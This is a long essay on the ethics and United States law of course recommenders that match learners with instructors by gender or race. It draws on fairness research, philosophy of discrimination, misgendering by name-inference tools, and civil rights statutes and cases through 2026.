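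Even with perfect labels, a fair average can hide unfairness within a group. When Boratto and colleagues added invented ratings for women's more popular courses, the exposure gap fell from 6.9 to 1.3 points, but the share of women's courses that appeared on anyone's list stayed at 14%. The extra exposure went to courses that were already getting some. Copying real ratings instead raised that share to 29%, so two corrections that look similar on a group measure can affect individual instructors very differently.

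Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, found something similar for users. They tested language-model recommenders on film, job and music data, and measured inequality in accuracy on a scale where 0 means everyone gets equally accurate recommendations. For one model recommending films, inequality was 0.13 between groups defined by gender, age and occupation, but 0.71 between individuals. Some difference was inevitable because group averages vary less than individuals do, but a platform that checked only the groups could easily miss how badly it served some people.

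A target can also interfere with what learners ask for. If a woman sets a filter for women instructors, a re-ranker that aims for 30% women on every list will put men back. If the target instead applies to all lists combined, the filtered lists count towards it and can leave fewer women on everyone else's lists. Suppose 200 of 1,000 learners use the filter and see only women, and the platform wants women to fill 30% of all places. The filtered lists already supply 20 of those 30 percentage points, so the software can meet its target while women fill only 12.5% of the places on the other lists. To avoid this, the platform has to leave the filtered lists out of the count.

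## Is it wrong to match learners by demographic attributes?

Engineers can build a recommender that matches learners by gender or race, or correct one that has learned to, but they still have to decide which is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually define discrimination as treating people on the basis of a social group they seem to belong to, such as a race or gender. Explicit matching fits that definition, but so does a scholarship for women in engineering, which many people support, so fitting it doesn't by itself make matching wrong.

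It also matters who decides to match learners this way. In explicit matching the designer decides, and in requested matching the learner does. In learned matching nobody decides, at least until someone notices the pattern.

### The case for matching

One argument for matching concerns groups that are rare among instructors:

1. A woman who finds only men teaching programming has some reason to think that women don't belong in the field.
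2. Where few women teach, a ranking that ignores gender will often show her none.
3. A platform should not discourage people from a subject because of their gender.
4. So the platform should make sure that she sees women who teach programming.

This is a good argument for showing her women instructors, but a platform could do that by showing a mixture to everyone. Supporters of matching also have to assume that women instructors' time is limited. It isn't for a recorded course, which any number of people can watch, but it often is for tutoring. If a service's only female physics tutor has time for 20 pupils and 100 want physics lessons, offering her equally to girls and boys may fill most of her places with boys. If she matters mainly as a role model for girls, the service has a reason to offer her to girls first.

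Supporters also argue that women are more likely to enrol when they see a woman instructor, and that a course platform should generally give people what they want, so it should show women instructors to women. As with the two sets of videos in the data science course, the weak step is inferring what each woman wants from what women want on average. The earlier example's click probabilities, 0.11 for courses taught by women and 0.10 for those taught by men, could arise if nine women in ten didn't care and the tenth clicked twice as often on courses taught by women, because 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.11. A ranker that can't tell these women apart will treat all of them as having a preference that only one in ten has. A filter lets the women who care choose women instructors without changing anyone else's list.

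In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) object more broadly to inferring what people want. They argue that users influence most recommenders only through the behaviour that designers choose to measure, so designers end up deciding what is good for users. They want designers to set the goals together with users and the people whose work the system recommends. A platform could ask women learners and instructors whether they want matching at all. This would be better than guessing from clicks, although a panel of women who voted for matching would not represent women who didn't want it.

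Another argument is that ignoring gender and race is not neutral. If past exclusion helped to produce a catalogue in which men teach most of the programming courses, a platform that treats everyone alike will pass on the effects of that exclusion. *The Indignities of Color Blindness* adds that ignoring race can itself demean people. An admissions office that considers every part of an applicant's background except race treats racial identity as inferior to other kinds of identity. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, argues that if bias has distorted someone's record, anyone who ignores race when reading it will misjudge that person.

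If raters mark women instructors down, for example, those instructors' star ratings are distorted records of this kind. But the remedy is to correct the ratings for every learner, so the argument justifies using the instructors' gender but gives no reason to use the learner's.

Taken together, these considerations support a much narrower kind of matching than a rule that pairs everyone by gender:

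1. The platform matches only learners whose group is under-represented in the subject, and gives everyone else a mixed list.
2. A randomised trial has found that matching helps these learners with something they value, such as passing the course.
3. Mixed exposure helps them less.
4. The benefit outweighs any harm to instructors and other learners.
5. The platform stops matching when the benefit stops, for instance after a learner's first course.
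6. So the platform may match these learners for now.

Nobody has established the premises, though someone who accepted them all would need a strong principle to reject the conclusion. The Wisconsin economics study gives some reason to think that matching for one course could be enough, but no platform has published evidence that matching helps learners more than mixed exposure does. In the programming course on edX, women did at least as well when a man and a woman welcomed them together as when only a woman did.

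Small average effects further weaken the argument that matching benefits learners. If having a woman instructor raises a woman's STEM grades by 0.036 SD, the matching effect in the Texas study, she would outscore an otherwise similar woman taught by a man about 51% of the time. An advantage this small is a poor reason for a platform to choose her instructor for her.

The lack of an average benefit from matching is a poor reason to refuse a learner who asks for a woman as her instructor. She may feel more comfortable asking a woman questions, or she may just prefer it. Platforms let people choose a language, a playback speed or a time of day without asking them to prove that they will learn more. Evidence that matching harmed her or someone else would count against her request. This argument from choice supports matching only when the learner requests it.

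### The case against matching

Opponents often object that matching treats a group average as if it were a fact about a person. They argue that a platform that infers a woman's preferences from her gender denies her right to be treated as an individual. Eidelson, a legal scholar, accepts that people have this right but not that such inferences necessarily violate it. He argues that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they shape their own lives through their choices. Respecting someone as an individual therefore means giving reasonable weight to what her choices reveal about her, and leaving room for her to choose differently in future. An employer who rejects an applicant over an old conviction, despite clear evidence that he has changed, fails to do this. In Eidelson's view, respect doesn't require anyone to ignore relevant information, including race, but generalising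 about a group becomes disrespectful when it leads someone to disregard better evidence about the person.

A woman on a platform with explicit matching might finish six programming courses, all taught by men, and rate every instructor highly. If the rule still fills her list with female instructors, the platform is ignoring choices that are better evidence about her than her gender is. Eidelson's account would give less reason to object if she were a newcomer, because she would have no past choices to ignore.

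Learned matching may do better on this point, because it uses her own history. But if it then shows her only women, she will have little chance to reveal a change of taste. It is also doubtful whether clicking on a thumbnail is the kind of choice by which people shape their lives. Requested matching doesn't raise the problem for learners, because the platform acts on what they asked for.

Another worry is that showing women instructors to women and men instructors to men seems to send learners a message about whom they are expected to learn from. Few people object when states refuse driving licences to people under 16, so drawing distinctions between people can't be wrong in itself. Deborah Hellman argues in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* that it is wrong when it demeans any of the people affected. In a later article, *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* (2014), she says that to demean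 someone, an act must express denigration and whoever performs it must have power over that person. What an act expresses depends on its context and history, and people can suffer this wrong without feeling humiliated, as did those who defied segregation and kept their pride.

Explicit matching by gender in a programming catalogue seems to meet the condition about power, since a large platform controls what learners see and much of what instructors earn. It is less clear whether the rule demeans anyone. Showing women instructors to women learners could easily mean "there are women here too", which demeans nobody. Showing men only male instructors is harder to read as harmless, because in a field where many people have doubted women's ability, it suggests that women are good enough to teach other women but not to teach men. On Hellman's account, a rule that pairs everyone by gender therefore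 seems more clearly wrong than one that applies only to women learners.

Hellman's account is harder to apply to learned matching, which nobody designed and few people can see. She recognises that policies without a clear symbolic meaning are a problem for a theory like hers, and modifies her view to address them. One could argue that learned matching demeans nobody if nobody can tell what it expresses. But if the company finds the pattern in its logs and keeps it because it brings in more clicks, it has made a decision, and its instructors could reasonably resent what that decision expresses about them.

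Opponents also argue that matching separates groups who would gain from contact. They assume that people from different groups need practice in dealing with one another as equals, and that courses are one place to get it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defends a similar view in *The Imperative of Integration*, which concerns Black and White Americans. According to Krishnamurthy's *Anderson on Democratic Ideals and Racial Integration*, she believes that citizens should interact freely and as equals in all institutions of civil society, and on voluntary terms in their private relationships. Anderson holds that segregation cuts Black Americans off from economic opportunities, stigmatises them and damages democracy. In a lecture reported in University Times' *CRSP lecturer*, she said that people can learn some things about others' problems only through personal contact.

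Suppose a university runs live online seminars, and its recommender has learned to suggest Black tutors' groups to Black students and White tutors' groups to White students. The students will mostly meet people of their own race in an institution where, on Anderson's view, they should be mixing. This objection applies even if nobody intended the separation and every student is satisfied with the seminar. It is much weaker for a recorded course with no forum, because people don't get to know a lecturer by watching videos.

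A university could use students' race without contradicting Anderson's argument. One chapter of her book is titled "The folly and incoherence of colorblindness", and a university that wanted integrated seminars might have to use race to mix them. *Toward a reconciliation of integration and racial solidarity* criticises Anderson for treating strong racial solidarity as an obstacle that citizens must overcome. It argues that integration can happen over time in a way that makes room for such solidarity. This gives some support to temporary matching, in which a Black student might begin with a Black tutor and later join mixed classes.

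Matching learners on request can also separate people, even when most learners don't ask for it. Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, discusses people who choose where to live partly from a mild preference about their neighbours' race. Each choice may be permissible, although together the choices do great harm. Suppose 500 women and 500 men choose between two equally good courses, one taught by a woman and one by a man. If 40% of each group choose an instructor of their own gender and everyone else picks at random, the woman's course gets 200 + 150 = 350 women and 150 men, which makes it 70% female although most learners had no preference. It would be unreasonable to blame any of them for this, but the platform can see the total and could mix the discussion groups across the two courses.

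The objection that matching hides options applies mainly when learners don't know they are being matched. A woman who is shown only courses taught by women may assume that these are the best courses, or the only ones, so the platform has made part of her choice for her. Every recommender hides nearly all of its catalogue, including one that recommends both male and female instructors, so the problem must be that the platform uses her gender to decide what to hide and gives her no way to find out.

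Moreau, in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom*, helps to explain why matching learners by demographic attributes could be wrong. Deliberative freedom is, roughly, the freedom to make decisions about one's life without one's race or gender, or other people's assumptions about them, getting in the way. Moreau argues that people have a right to this freedom only in some circumstances, but that both direct and indirect discrimination can violate that right. So the matching would not be excused just because the software learned the pattern by itself. The size of the loss matters, however, and missing a few good lecturers in introductory programming is a small loss compared with never seeing the subject at all.

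A platform with an explicit rule could answer most of this objection by adding a note, such as "We show you women instructors first because your profile says you are a woman", and a switch to turn the rule off. But the note would also make the message about whom the learner should learn from much more obvious. Matching that a system has learned from data is harder to disclose, because the company first has to discover it.

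Finally, matching can leave minority instructors with fewer students. They haven't agreed to this, and learners can't consent for them, so the objection applies to matching that learners request as well as to hidden matching. In the example with 1,000 learners (200 of them women) and ten courses (three taught by women), the women instructors lost a third of their students when everyone was matched by gender.

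Matching only the women learners has the opposite result. If the 200 women go to the three women instructors and the 800 men spread evenly over all ten courses, each woman instructor gets about 147 learners (67 women and 80 men). Each male instructor gets 80, instead of the 100 under an even split. The male instructors could now complain, especially if the platform pays instructors per learner. Their complaint would be weaker if biased ratings had given them part of their earlier audience.

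### Requests from faith, fear and prejudice

Three people ask a tutoring service for a tutor of a particular gender. One is a woman who, for religious reasons, avoids being alone with men outside her family. The second is a student whom a male tutor once harassed. The third is a man who wants a male tutor because he thinks women can't understand physics. All three use the same filter, and the service can't tell their reasons apart.

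The religious woman isn't judging how well men teach. She could agree that a man is the best physics tutor in the country and still decline him. The harassed student does generalise about men, but she needn't believe that most of them are dangerous. She has no reliable way to check beforehand whether a tutor is safe, and she is the one who suffers if she guesses wrong. The prejudiced man can see the women's degrees, experience and reviews. On Eidelson's account, his request is disrespectful because he disregards this better evidence and judges the tutors by their gender.

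Hellman's account puts more weight on the service. The man's request expresses a low opinion of women, but one customer has little power over a tutor. The service has a great deal, and it uses some of that power on his behalf when it removes every woman from his results. It does the same for the other two, but their requests don't express the idea that men are worth less.

The service could ask people for their reasons, but then honest people would have to disclose their religion or a traumatic experience, while a prejudiced person could lie. It could refuse all such requests, but the people with the strongest reasons might then go without a tutor. Allowing only women to use the filter would exclude a man whose religion has the same rule or who was abused by a woman. All these policies would do more harm to people with good reasons than to people with bad ones.

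A more promising approach is to offer the filter where the good reasons for it mostly apply. Concerns about safety and modesty are strongest in live, one-to-one sessions, especially in person. They are usually weaker for recorded lectures, though someone who has been assaulted may not want to listen to a man's voice for ten hours either. Anderson's distinction between civil institutions and private life also supports treating the two differently, because a tutor at a pupil's kitchen table is closer to private life than a lecturer with 50,000 viewers. A service therefore has more reason to offer the filter for live tutoring than for recorded lectures.

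The service can also protect tutors from much of the harm. Suppose it has 100 pupils and ten equally good tutors, five women and five men, and 20 pupils insist on a man. It can send those 20 and 30 of the other pupils to the men, and the remaining 50 to the women, so that every tutor has ten pupils. This works as long as no more than half of the pupils insist on a man and the rest are happy with either. But no ranking can change the fact that the women work for a service where some customers reject them because of their gender.

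### People the categories don't fit

Matching by gender assumes that the platform knows everyone's gender and that there are only two genders. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 papers published between 1995 and 2017 on automatic gender recognition, software that guesses people's gender from photographs or videos. About 95% of the papers treated gender as binary, and 72% treated it as unchangeable. In one paper, the researchers noticed that their system had labelled a person female and wrote that they suspected "a man in a wig". Keyes points out that they never considered that the person might be transgender.

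Keyes describes misgendering, or referring to someone as a gender they are not, as a harm in itself, and cites research linking it to lower self-esteem. One paper in the field proposed billboards that would advertise cars to men and dresses to women. A transgender man who saw the billboard switch to dresses would know that it had classified him as a woman. Keyes warns that recommenders could misgender people more blatantly by recommending the many products labelled "for men" or "for women". A course platform that offered him "women instructors for women like you" would also misgender him.

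Software that guesses from names has similar problems. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed 19,924 authors of social science articles and compared the gender they stated with the guesses of the most popular tool. It was wrong for 4.6% of them overall, but the errors were very unequal:

| Group | Share the tool misgendered |
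|---|---|
| Men | About 2% |
| Women | About 7% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

The figures for men and women follow from the overall rate and the finding that the tool was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. Most of the transgender people it misgendered were also non-binary.

If these rates held on a course platform, a rule that showed women instructors to women would miss 43 of every 100 Chinese women who teach there, and so would a filter that let learners search for women instructors. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that keeping only the tool's high-confidence guesses disproportionately excludes people from Asian countries. Some people also don't want software to guess their gender. Lockhart and colleagues mention people who use initials or choose an androgynous name so that others can't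 assign them one.

The errors made by software that infers gender fall mostly on the same people, those who are transgender or non-binary, wherever a company uses it. Better accuracy wouldn't help non-binary people, because none of the software's possible outputs is correct for them. Keyes therefore has good reason to reject the defense that these groups are a small part of the population and that every algorithm makes mistakes.

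Asking people their gender is more accurate and more respectful than guessing, as *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* also concludes. But the platform must still decide how to use the answer. If a learner is non-binary and none of the programming instructors are, a matching rule must either leave the list unchanged or treat the learner as a woman or a man. Learned matching stores no label, but it can produce the same list as a wrong label would. For example, it can show a transgender woman what it usually shows men because her viewing history resembles theirs.

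Mixed exposure avoids the question for learners because it doesn't use their gender. It still needs some information about instructors' gender, but a platform can estimate the overall mix without labelling anyone. If 77% of people called Leslie are women, labelling every Leslie a woman will be wrong for 23% of them. The platform can instead count 100 Leslies as 77 women and 23 others. Lockhart and colleagues recommend such totals over individual labels. Totals are good enough for an audit, but to move particular women up a list, the platform has to know which instructors are women, and it should find out by asking them.

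### Are race and gender alike?

People don't choose their race or gender, and both have been grounds for keeping people out of schools and professions, so one could conclude that the same rule should govern both. Clarke (2025), in *Scrutinizing Sex*, describes the simplest such rule, which forbids classifying people by race or sex at all. This rule is easy to state and hard to evade, but Clarke notes that it is insensitive to context, so the purpose and effects of a classification make no difference. It would forbid giving girls the first offer of a rare female physics tutor as well as keeping girls out of physics.

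On Hellman's account, the answer can differ between attributes, because what an act expresses depends on its history. Many people accept separate changing rooms and sports teams for women and men, but separate facilities for Black and White people recall laws meant to subordinate Black people. A platform that matched White learners with White instructors would therefore send a worse message than one that matched men with men, even if both used the same software.

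However, custom is not always a good guide. People once thought it natural to teach girls needlework and boys science, but that didn't make it harmless. Eidelson separates acts that are disrespectful only because of their current social meaning from acts that would be disrespectful anyway. He suggests that when an act of the first kind serves a good purpose, it may be better to change its meaning than to give it up. He has in mind policies that bring races together, so it isn't obvious that he would extend the point to matching, which can keep them apart.

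The likely benefits and harms of matching also both seem larger for race than for gender. The best evidence of large gains comes from Black children with Black teachers, while sharing a teacher's gender mostly has small effects. But separating learners by race probably does more damage. Most women and men have relatives and friends of the other gender, whereas many Black and White Americans live in different neighbourhoods, and a course may be one of the few places where they meet. This makes a strong case for hiring more Black tutors, whom learners of every race could meet, and a weaker case for automatically matching Black learners with them.

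Requests for a tutor of a particular race also differ from requests by gender. Religious rules about modesty concern gender and rarely race. A Black learner whom White tutors have insulted has a reason much like the harassed student's, but it is hard to think of a comparable reason for most White learners who want a White tutor. If the real concern is language or accent, the service can offer a language filter. A race filter would serve both learners equally, and the service can't distinguish their reasons any better than it can with gender. It could instead let tutors describe their background and experience in their own words, which would help the Black learner find someone she trusts without letting anyone exclude a whole race.

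Racial categories also don't transfer well between countries. Lockhart and colleagues note that "African American" can't represent racial divisions within Africa, so a worldwide platform would need different categories in different countries. Even within one country, a platform that matches by both race and gender has to rank them. If no Black woman teaches the course that a Black woman wants, the platform must decide whether a Black man or a White woman is the closer match. She may have a clear preference or may not care about either attribute, and the platform would have to ask her to find out.

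## What does United States law allow?

American law restricts matching by race more tightly than matching by gender. It also restricts rules that people write more tightly than patterns that software learns. How much of the law applies depends on who runs the recommender and whether they receive federal money.

### Who has to obey which laws

The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds state and local governments, including public schools and state universities, but not private companies. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination "on the ground of race, color, or national origin" in any programme that receives federal money. Title IX, passed in 1972, forbids sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. Nearly all private universities take federal money, so they must obey both statutes.

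A company that sells courses directly to the public usually receives no federal grants, so neither Title VI nor Title IX applies to it. Its main obligations come from state law, its own promises to customers, and Section 1981, a federal law on racial discrimination in contracts. No general federal law bars it from treating customers differently by sex. The federal law on public accommodations covers places such as hotels and restaurants, and it doesn't prohibit sex discrimination.

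A university that licenses a company's recommender for its own students is still responsible for how its programmes treat them.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, even without hostility. *Disparate impact* means that a rule that doesn't use the characteristic still burdens one group more than another, without a good enough justification. For example, a university might suggest advanced programming only to students who took programming at school. If 60% of the men and 30% of the women did, the rule has a disparate impact on women, although nobody's gender affects the decision.

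Explicitly matching learners by a demographic attribute is disparate treatment almost by definition, and the matching rule itself is the evidence. Matching that a system learns from data is much harder to challenge. A learner can't detect it from her own recommendations, and the platform owns the data on other users that she would need to prove it. If the system was trained only on behaviour, she may also be unable to show that anyone intended the result.

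In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a legislature discriminates intentionally only if it acts "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. The Court therefore upheld a hiring preference for veterans that overwhelmingly favoured men. A university that discovers learned matching and keeps it for the extra clicks could use the same defence. The discovery would still help a claimant, because courts can infer intent from circumstances, including what officials knew.

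The law is less clear when gender is one of the model's inputs. If changing only that input changes the recommendations, the system treats otherwise identical learners differently by gender. A claimant could reasonably call that disparate treatment, even though no engineer wrote a rule to match learners by gender.

### The rules on gender

A public institution that classifies people by sex needs an "exceedingly persuasive justification". The Supreme Court applied this test in *United States v. Virginia* (1996), when it ruled that the Virginia Military Institute could not exclude women. The classification must serve an important objective and be substantially related to it. The state cannot invent the justification after someone sues, or rely on broad generalisations about women and men. Virginia had argued that most women would not suit the institute's harsh training, but the Court held that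 this did not justify excluding the women who would.

An average preference for women instructors is a generalisation of this kind, so it would be a weak defence for matching every woman student with a woman instructor. A university could make a stronger case by arguing that it is correcting a disadvantage, but only in subjects where women face one. In *Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan* (1982), a state nursing school that excluded men claimed to be compensating women for past discrimination. The Court rejected this because women already dominated nursing. The argument is more plausible in programming, where women are a minority.

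Title IX has more specific rules. Under 34 CFR 106.34, an institution may not run education programmes "separately on the basis of sex" or require or refuse participation on that basis, with exceptions for such things as contact sports. The regulation also allows some single-sex classes if they are substantially related to an important objective, participation is voluntary and the school treats both sexes evenhandedly. As the U.S. Department of Education's *Guidance on Notification of New Single-Sex Regulations* (2007) explains, that permission covers nonvocational classes in elementary and secondary schools, so a university can't rely on it.

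The closest federal guidance on matching teachers is the U.S. Department of Education's (2014) question-and-answer document on single-sex classes. According to slides by NCWGE, a coalition that works on equal education for women and girls, the employment section bars schools from assigning teachers to these classes by sex or assuming that women will teach girls better. Guidance is an agency's reading of the law, and the agency can withdraw it. But if a school can't choose a woman to teach an all-girls class because she is a woman, it would be odd if it could use software to match individual girls with women for the same reason.

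A recommender that reorders a list doesn't stop anyone from enrolling, so section 106.34 may not cover it. Two other sections of the U.S. Department of Education's Title IX regulations fit better. Section 106.31 forbids institutions to provide services differently on the basis of sex. Section 106.36 covers counselling, and generally forbids materials that treat students differently by sex. If a counselling instrument leads to a disproportionate number of women or men in a course of study, the institution must make sure that discrimination in the instrument isn't the cause. A university course recommender serves much the same purpose as those materials, though no court appears to have applied the section to one.

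This would matter most if a recommender learned to match women and men with different subjects, because the university must investigate an unequal result, even though that result alone would not make it liable.

### The rules on race

Courts apply *strict scrutiny* when a public institution classifies people by race. The institution must have a compelling interest, and its use of race must be narrowly tailored, meaning no more than that interest requires. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA, 2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found that the programmes' goals were too vague to measure, that they relied on stereotypes, and that they had no clear end point. Harvard is private, but the Court applied the same standard to it through Title VI.

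A university could measure whether race matching raises pass rates, and could set an end date for the matching. It would still have to explain why it couldn't get the same benefit without using race, for example by training tutors better or letting every student meet a varied group of tutors.

The Court also considered the role-model argument in *Wygant v. Jackson Board of Education* (1986). A school district had protected some minority teachers from layoffs, partly so that minority pupils would have role models. In the main opinion, four of the nine justices rejected that justification and warned that the idea "that black students are better off with black teachers" could lead back to segregated schools. The studies described earlier give that idea more support than it had in 1986, but evidence of a benefit doesn't by itself satisfy strict scrutiny.

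Section 1981 extends part of this protection to private business. It gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". This right covers the benefits and conditions of a contract as well as the decision to sign one. The law applies to race, not sex, and only to intentional discrimination.

In *Ferrill v. Parker Group* (1999), a case under Section 1981, a telephone marketing firm had assigned Black callers to ring Black voters and White callers to ring White voters before an election. A federal appeals court held that assigning the work by race was unlawful even without racial hostility. Good intentions are not a defence either. In 2024 another panel of the same court ruled that a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women probably broke Section 1981. A company that assigned its tutors to learners by race would have difficulty distinguishing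 its practice from the telephone firm's.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

For decades, federal agencies could act against disparate impact under Title VI, even if it was unintended. The Education Department's regulations on this dated back more than 60 years (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026, *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*). If a policy disproportionately affected students of one race, the university had to show that the policy was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed.

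In 2001, the Supreme Court ruled on Martha Sandoval's lawsuit against Alabama for offering its driving test only in English. *Alexander v. Sandoval* held that private plaintiffs could sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, so individuals could no longer enforce the disparate-impact regulations in court. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the regulations were valid, and left their enforcement to the agencies.

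The agencies have now largely given it up:

- On April 23, 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible".
- On December 10, 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from the Title VI regulations for organisations that the department funds.
- On July 24, 2026, the U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026) did the same for schools and universities.
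- In November 2026 the two departments withdrew seven guidance documents, on subjects including racial harassment and the treatment of English learners, as The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reports.

The U.S. Department of Education argues that disparate-impact rules caused discrimination by making schools consider race and balance their results by group. This argument has some merit, because a university that fears liability for unequal recommendations has an incentive to adjust them by race. Critics reply that schools will keep harmful policies if nobody investigates them. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that 60 civil rights and education groups object that discrimination isn't always explicit. Learned matching illustrates their concern, since there may be no discriminatory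 intent to find.

The change may not be permanent. The Education Department skipped the usual period for public comment, and the law firm Nixon Peabody expects legal challenges, according to its briefing for universities, *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026). However, at least one court has also limited disparate-impact enforcement. In September 2026 a federal judge permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing certain disparate-impact requirements against Louisiana entities, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations*.

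Suppose a university finds that its course adviser shows a computer vision course to 80% of White students and 10% of equally interested Black students. Before July 2026, the Education Department could have demanded a justification based on the difference alone. It now needs evidence that the university intended to discriminate. If the university responds by adding a bonus for Black students, it uses race explicitly and risks a different investigation. According to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* (2026), the administration has threatened to punish schools for any consideration of race. The university would be much safer if it stopped the adviser from using students' race, or showed the course to everyone with the right interests.

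The university can still measure the problem. Nixon Peabody points out that institutions must keep data showing whether they comply with Title VI, and that this data can help them prove they applied neutral criteria consistently.

The Title VI changes don't apply to sex. In July 2026, the Education Department separately withdrew old vocational education guidelines that had told counsellors not to steer students towards careers by race or sex. The U.S. Department of Education's *Rescinding Guidelines for Eliminating Discrimination and Denial of Services* (2026) states that schools' obligations under the regulations themselves remain the same.

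### State civil rights laws

State laws matter most for commercial platforms. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles people to "full and equal accommodations, advantages, facilities, privileges, or services" in every business establishment, whatever their sex or race. Courts have applied it to online businesses. In *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), the California Supreme Court ruled that discounts for women at car washes and bars violated the Act, so a business can't defend different treatment as a harmless promotion. A customer who wins a lawsuit can recover at least $4,000 for each violation, so a rule that violates the Act for thousands of learners would be expensive.

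The Unruh Act generally requires intentional discrimination, so it applies more easily to explicit matching than to learned matching. But a company can still be sued under the Act over what its software does. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court let a woman sue Facebook for allegedly withholding insurance advertisements from her because of her age and gender. She alleged that Facebook's own delivery software had used both.

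The District of Columbia (D.C.) Human Rights Act goes further. It forbids a business to deny anyone "full and equal enjoyment" of its services, directly or indirectly, for a reason based even partly on race, sex or certain other characteristics. It covers businesses with no physical location in the District and services that are free. Courts there also recognise disparate-impact claims, so the Act suited a case about an algorithm.

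### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued Meta in the D.C. Superior Court on February 11, 2025. It alleges in *ERC v. Meta* (2025) that Meta disproportionately steers advertisements for for-profit colleges to Black users and those for public colleges to White users. Imana and colleagues measured this pattern in their audit.

The first claim is that Meta denies Black users equal enjoyment of a service, personalised advertising, because of their race or proxies for it, which would break the Human Rights Act and, through it, the District's consumer protection law. The second is that Meta misleads users by telling them it chooses advertisements for relevance and value, without disclosing that race plays a part.

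Judge Yvonne Williams rejected all of Meta's arguments for dismissal in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (July 24, 2025). Meta argued that the Center had shown neither intent nor an unjustified disparate impact. Williams found it enough at this stage that the Center had identified a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, and linked it to a racial difference in who sees what.

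Meta also relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for material that other people post. Williams held that the alleged harm came from how Meta steered the advertisements, not from what the colleges had written in them. Other courts might disagree. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect, but in 2025 one in Richmond held that the section did protect Facebook's ranking of posts. Section 230 offers less protection to a platform that makes its own courses, because the material isn't someone else's.

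The July 2025 order, which appears to be the latest ruling in the case, decided only that the case could continue. Williams had to assume that the Center's allegations were true, and Meta can still contest them or argue that its system is justified. The order also doesn't bind other courts, because it came from a trial judge. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* nevertheless presents the ruling as a model for using state law against algorithmic discrimination. Its author used to work for one of the groups representing the Center.

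A learner in D.C. could bring a similar claim against a course platform that steered women and men to different subjects. A claim about different instructors for the same subject would be weaker if the courses were equally good, because it would be harder to say what the learner had lost. The misrepresentation argument might work better. If a platform says it recommends courses based on "your interests" when gender also affects the list, she could argue that the description is misleading. Under the parts of D.C. consumer law that Williams discussed, she wouldn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive her or that anyone believed the description.

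### State AI laws

Colorado passed the best-known state law on discrimination by AI in 2024. Lawmakers couldn't agree on revisions, so they postponed its start to June 30, 2026. The original text therefore shows what such a law might require, but a platform should check the current version before relying on it.

As passed, the law covered systems that play a substantial part in "consequential" decisions, including those about access to education. Their developers and users had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law. It might have covered a system that decides who gets into a programme, but ranking ten programming courses probably isn't consequential enough. The law exempted systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity. A platform could have cited this exemption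 to defend recommending women instructors to women, but it would have had to show that the system had no other purpose.

Other states have made narrower rules. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. California's privacy regulations give people rights over certain automated decisions from January 2027. In education, the regulations cover decisions about admissions, credentials, suspensions and expulsions, but not ordinary course recommendations.

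In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the order criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. A platform can't assume that any of these state laws will survive unchanged, but the older civil rights laws apply to software regardless.

### The four cases at a public university

No court appears to have ruled on whether a course recommender may match learners with instructors by race, gender or other demographic attributes. In the tables below, "settled" means a statute or a high court's decision answers the question directly, and "inference" means the answer comes from applying such rules to a new situation.

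| | By gender | By race |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit matching | Probably unlawful (inference) | Almost certainly unlawful (strict scrutiny is settled; the result is a strong inference) |
| Requested matching | Uncertain (inference) | Probably unlawful (inference) |
| Learned matching from behaviour alone | Constitutional claim needs proof of intent (settled); Title IX may require a check of the system (inference) | Private claim needs proof of intent (settled) |
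| Mixed exposure by a neutral method | Lawful (strong inference) | Lawful (strong inference) |

Explicit matching by gender would be easiest to defend in a narrow form, such as giving women first access to the few women who tutor programming. Title IX regulations have long let institutions take lawful steps to overcome conditions that limited one sex's participation. But a man who lost a tutoring place would have a serious complaint, and the U.S. Department of Education's *Questions and Answers Regarding OCR's Interpretation of Title IX* (2020) treats both preferences and outright restrictions by sex as matters for its civil rights office. The university would need evidence that matching works and that a list of both men and women tutors doesn't.

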